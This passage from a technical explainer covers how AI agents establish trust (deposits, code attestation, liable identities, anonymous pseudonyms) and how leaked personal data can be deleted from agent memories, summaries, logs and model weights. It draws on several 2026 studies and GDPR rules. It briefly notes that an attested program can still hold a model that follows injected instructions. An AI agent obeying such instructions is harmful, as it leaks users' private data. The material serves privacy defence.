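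Deposits also require someone to judge whether misconduct took place. Friedman and Resnick preferred plain entry fees because they need no judge. They noted that a fee high enough to deter misconduct by wealthy participants can keep poorer ones out. A large deposit could likewise exclude a small clinic.

Another substitute is proof of the code that an agent runs. Some processors have a protected area that can sign a fingerprint of the program inside it, a procedure called attestation. Alternatively, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular result. ERC-8004 provides for both in its validation registry, which nobody had deployed by May 2026.

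Attestation works from the first contact and makes Sybils much less useful, because 1,000 copies of an approved program are no less safe than one. It could also help with a problem that message contracts don't solve. If the employer proves that its calendar agent runs behind an approved reference monitor, the user's assistant has some reason to believe that the monitor will enforce "do not forward". But the proof shows only which program is running. An approved program can still contain a language model that follows injected instructions, and the proof doesn't cover what people do with data after it leaves the protected area.

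The third substitute is an identity traceable to a legally liable person or company. This requires the kind of authority that Douceur found necessary, which does not exist in what Reid and colleagues call open environments. Where such an authority exists, it should limit influence per principal, because a verified person can still register many agents, as in SAGA. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and its public identity. This link should make it harder for an owner to replace the code and keep the old reputation. So far they have measured the overhead of checking this link in a prototype.

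A verified identity doesn't have to be public. Friedman and Resnick describe an intermediary that gives each person only one pseudonym per marketplace without learning which one:

1. The person creates a new key and disguises it by multiplying it with a random number.
2. She signs the disguised key with her real identity and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has no pseudonym yet and signs the disguised key.
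4. She removes the disguise. The signature remains valid for the key, which is now her pseudonym.

This prevents Sybils and fresh starts, but it doesn't give a victim anyone to sue. Liability requires that someone can uncover the name after misconduct, and that the person named is within a court's reach and can pay.

| Ground for trust | Works for a newcomer | What it requires | What it leaves open |
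|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | no | Separate and honest raters | Leaks that raters don't notice |
| Deposit | yes | Someone to judge misconduct | Gains larger than the expected loss |
| Proof of code | yes | Special hardware or cryptographic proofs | Flaws in the code, and misuse of data outside it |
| Liable principal | yes | An identity check and a working court | Owners who are out of reach or can't pay |

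The user's assistant can choose among these based on the data it is about to send. It needs none of them to ask a clinic about its opening hours. Before it sends the reason for the visit, it should know which legal entity runs the clinic, and a medical regulator's credential can establish this without any ratings. Reputation can then help it choose among the licensed clinics. If an anonymous agent offers to summarise the user's medical records, neither an ERC-8004 score nor a high place in Anduin's ranking justifies sending them.

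## Deleting data that has already spread

Suppose the defences failed, and the user's assistant included her diagnosis when it reported her absence. The employer's calendar agent stored the message in its memory and later mentioned the diagnosis in a weekly summary for her manager. The employer's message log and the assistant's memory also hold copies. If the employer has since trained a model on its logs, the diagnosis may also be in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The user wants the diagnosis deleted everywhere except at the clinic.

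Deleting the original message would leave most of this in place. In a survey of deletion methods, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of residue:

- **Content residue** is text that someone can still read, such as the copy in the log.
- **Behavioural residue** affects what an agent does. The calendar agent might keep the user off business trips without having stored the reason.
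- **Derivational residue** lets someone reconstruct the fact from material based on it, such as a summary that mentions weekly treatment and light duties.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a test of how much summaries still reveal. The researchers hid invented secrets in 50 chat histories and tried to extract them after deletion. With Gemma 3 12B, deleting only the raw text left a leakage score of 0.20, where 0 means that no secret came out. Rewriting the summaries lowered the score to 0.11, and deleting both the text and the summaries brought it to zero.

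Commercial agents have the same problem. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with invented users in June and July 2026. Deleting everything reduced leaks substantially, but all five agents still revealed some personal facts, including health details. Users can't check this from the list of saved memories, which showed about 20% less than the agents had stored.

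### A deletion procedure

The survey divides deletion into seven stages, from the request to later maintenance. For the diagnosis, they could look like this:

1. Establish exactly what to delete, and check that the person asking is entitled to it. Otherwise an attacker could use false requests to destroy data.
2. List every system that may hold a copy, and mark those that the operator can't inspect.
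3. Use provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, to find the copies and everything derived from them.
4. Block these records from retrieval at once, then delete them or rebuild them from other sources.
5. Update linked copies and notify outside recipients.
6. Test the result by asking for the diagnosis and by trying to infer it from what remains.
7. Repeat the tests after anything that could bring the data back, such as restoring a backup.

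### Finding everything derived from a message

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing the matching content and all messages derived from it. The labels described earlier could provide the records this requires if the software stores the labels with every memory.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, apply the same cautious rule as for labels and treat everything in the model's context as a source of whatever it writes. Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources:

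key of a summary = H(keys of all its sources, a secret value for this summary)

H is a one-way function. If the calendar agent used Linera, forgetting the message would destroy the secret from which the software computes the message's key. The software could then no longer compute the key of the weekly summary, or of anything based on it. Copies in old backups would also become unreadable, without anyone having to find them.

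In the largest test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote memories of long conversations that contained 71 planted secrets. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had an independent key, and none with Linera.

The drawback is that Linera also erases harmless memories if the model saw the forgotten message while writing them. If a random share p of messages is deleted, a memory based on f messages survives with a probability of about

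(1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance. In the test, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and reused old summaries. It erased only 3.8% when the model worked from four messages at a time, and the agent also answered questions better. An operator who expects deletion requests should therefore have the model write memories from short excerpts.

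Linera's guarantee holds only if nobody copied the secret key material before the deletion, so the operator has to keep that material out of ordinary backups. The guarantee also doesn't cover a diagnosis that the user repeated in another message, or text that has left the encrypted store.

### Testing by asking and by inference

An agent that answers "I don't know" may simply have failed to find the information. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCut* with 456 invented secrets that someone could also work out by combining ordinary records. In the appointment example, these could be a series of Tuesday absences, a parking receipt from the clinic's street and a request to avoid certain foods at a team lunch.

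The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. In the simplest memory design, agents using their own search still answered 57% to 60% of questions about the secrets. The same models answered 96% to 99% when given the relevant surviving records directly. Across all five memory designs, models given those records answered 85% to 99%. Letting a model choose ten more messages to delete lowered that range only to 39–76%, although deleting the right three would have been enough on average.

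These rates apply to a well-informed attacker, because the researchers created evidence for every secret and gave it to the model. Many real secrets will leave less evidence. An operator should still test both by asking the agent and by trying to infer the secret from the evidence, since asking alone would have missed much of what remained. Deleting all the evidence may not be possible, because the employer needs some record of the user's absences.

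### Asking an agent to forget

Many users will simply tell the agent to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a benchmark called BEMULA from 135 such requests in 50 long conversations. It covers six types:

| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | Forget my diagnosis |
| Several facts | Forget my diagnosis and the name of my clinic |
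| A category | Forget everything about my health |
| An inference | Forget that I am probably having treatment, which I never told you |
| A period | Forget what I told you in March |
| A replacement | Forget my old address and use the new one |

Each conversation also had a version without the request. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew the fact in that version. The researchers tested six memory systems, as well as models that read the whole conversation without a separate memory. These are the results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

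| System | Forgot when asked directly | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted tricks | Requests fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no memory system | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% | 0.7% |
| LangMem | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| A-MEM | 29.5% | 54.0% | 21.2% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 17.9% | 84.7% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% | 0% |
| LightMem | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 0% |
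| Plain search over stored messages | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The tricks included role play and yes-or-no guessing. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) with any of the three models tested. The pass mark is strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails every request in that conversation. But none of the systems forgot reliably by the easier standards in the other columns either.

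The main reason is that most of these systems can't delete data in response to a request made in conversation. Plain search stores "forget my diagnosis" as another message. LangMem can delete data, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it removed too much, keeping only 20% of the unrelated facts.

BEMULA doesn't test delete functions that ordinary code calls directly. These should be more reliable, but they can still leave copies. Ameur and colleagues used Mem0's delete function on every memory that matched the topics to be forgotten. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned the three planted secrets, but all three were still in Mem0's files, partly because Mem0 keeps a history of deleted text.

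### Recovery from weights, memory and tools

Using a language model normally doesn't change its weights, so the diagnosis gets into the weights only if someone trains a model on the messages. Removing it then requires machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough for agents, because an agent can recall a fact from the model's weights, retrieve it from memory, or find it again with a tool. An assistant whose model has unlearned the diagnosis could still come across it in an old email from the clinic.

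They tested this on models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods to remove ten of those authors, then gave the agents a memory and a search tool. They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. With the method that worked best on Qwen3-8B, the score for the forgotten authors fell from 43.6% to 16.8%. It rose to 30.1% with memory and 36.9% with both memory and search.

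A note to one of the paper's figures states that neither the memory nor the search files contained the forgotten information. Unlearning had also lowered the model's score on questions about the other authors from 43.4% to 19.1%. The apparent recovery may therefore be a general improvement in answers from memory, without the deleted facts coming back. Search alone lowered every score. The three routes are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how often agents recover deleted facts from memory or through tools.

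### Backflow and the synchronised method

Data deleted from only an agent's memory or only its weights can also return from the other. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. If the employer removes the diagnosis only from the weights, the agent can retrieve it from memory and include it in new text, which may later become training data. If the employer removes it only from memory, the model can reproduce it from its weights, and the agent may save it again.

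Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory first so that the later training doesn't draw on contaminated records:

1. The software puts the record on a block list, which it checks at every retrieval.
2. It follows a graph of dependencies to the summaries and other entries derived from the record. It deletes entries that have no other source and keeps shared ones.
3. It deletes the record itself and its entry in the search index.
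4. It trains the model further to minimise

error on data to keep + λT² × distance from a random model on data to forget

This pulls the model's answers on the data to forget towards those of an untrained model with random weights. The number λ sets the strength of this pull, and T evens out the probabilities that the two models assign to possible answers.

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. The model had to forget 100 exam questions. The last column shows how well an attacker could tell whether a question had been in the training data; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

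| What was cleaned | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on new questions | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both (SBU) | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

In a separate test of the memory, retrieval found all the targeted entries before deletion and none afterwards.

A model can answer exam questions from general medical knowledge, so the remaining 73% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that SBU failed. A model that had never seen these questions would probably score around 90% on them, as it would on other new questions. SBU therefore seems to suppress answers rather than return the model to its earlier state. Exam accuracy is also weak evidence of whether someone could still extract one patient's diagnosis.

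SBU also keeps shared entries, so if the weekly summary draws on other messages too, it may remain with the diagnosis still in it. Linera would erase the whole summary, including the harmless parts. SBU's last step also requires access to the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may miss information that flows between agents through shared knowledge. In the appointment example, a graph kept by the assistant's operator would end at the message to the employer.

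### What the law requires after data has been passed on

The operator depends on notices to get copies held by others deleted. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can require a controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use her data, to erase it without undue delay. This right applies on certain grounds, such as when she withdraws the consent on which the use was based. It has exceptions, such as records that the law requires a clinic to keep. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants links to it and copies of it erased.

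Article 19 covers data that a controller has disclosed to particular recipients. The controller must inform each of them of the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who the recipients are if she asks. If the monitor logs each release, as recommended earlier, the log shows whom to notify.

The law is less clear about how thorough a deletion has to be. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes one fine for deleting too little and another for notifying too widely. French regulators fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts but keeping the data. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for forwarding search removal requests to the websites that had published the content. Those websites had not received the data from Google, so the case doesn't conflict with the duty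 to notify recipients, but it suggests that an agent shouldn't send deletion notices to everyone who might have a copy.

The notice should identify the message by a reference number, because repeating the diagnosis would create another copy. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that even the pattern of deletions can reveal something. If every Tuesday entry disappears from a calendar, a colleague may guess that the deleted entries had something in common.

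### What an operator can prove

An operator could present the request, the list of copies, a log of what it deleted, the notices it sent, and the test results. A log can show that the software destroyed a key, but not that nobody had copied the key earlier, so Ameur and colleagues go too far when they write that a Linera operator can show that no key to the forgotten data exists anywhere.

A recipient's confirmation is weaker evidence still. Xu and colleagues warn that it may show only that the request arrived. They propose reporting two figures:

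tested = places tested / all places that may hold the data

passed = places tested without finding the data / all places that may hold the data

The diagnosis may be in five places: the assistant's memory, the calendar agent's memory, the summary, the log and the employer's model. If the assistant's operator can test only the assistant's memory and finds nothing, it has tested 20% of the places and found 20% clear. If the employer then allows tests of the calendar agent's memory and the summary, and only the summary still contains the diagnosis, the operator has tested 60% and found 40% clear. Both percentages are of all five places, including the untested log and model. They are too high if the list leaves out a place that holds a copy.

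The survey, which covers research up to 25 August 2026, found no study that tested plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together, so it is unclear how well deletion works when a notice arrives late or one agent fails to act on it. An agent that was offline during the deletion could also reconnect and copy the diagnosis back into shared memory. Xu and colleagues recommend deliberately causing such failures in tests and checking for the data again after later updates.

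### Expiry dates and hostile recipients

An expiry date, like the lifetime in MNC's message contracts, avoids some of these problems. If the absence message expires on Tuesday at 16:00, the employer's software deletes it without a request, even if the assistant no longer exists. But the sender has to choose the date in advance, and the software has to apply it to every summary and backup. If the lifetime is too short, the software could delete a record that payroll still needs.

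Deletion on request can handle changes that nobody foresaw, such as a user withdrawing her consent, but the sender has to be able to reach every recipient. It works best together with automatic expiry, with short lifetimes for routine messages and deletion requests for data that has to be kept longer.

Neither works against a hostile recipient. Once an agent has read the diagnosis, its owner can copy it to a place where no monitor checks and destroying a key has no effect, then claim to have deleted it. A contract or a fine may deter an owner whom a court can identify and reach. Otherwise, the user has to assume that the recipient will keep the data. She can then only replace exposed details that are replaceable, such as a password or card number, which doesn't help if the data is a diagnosis.
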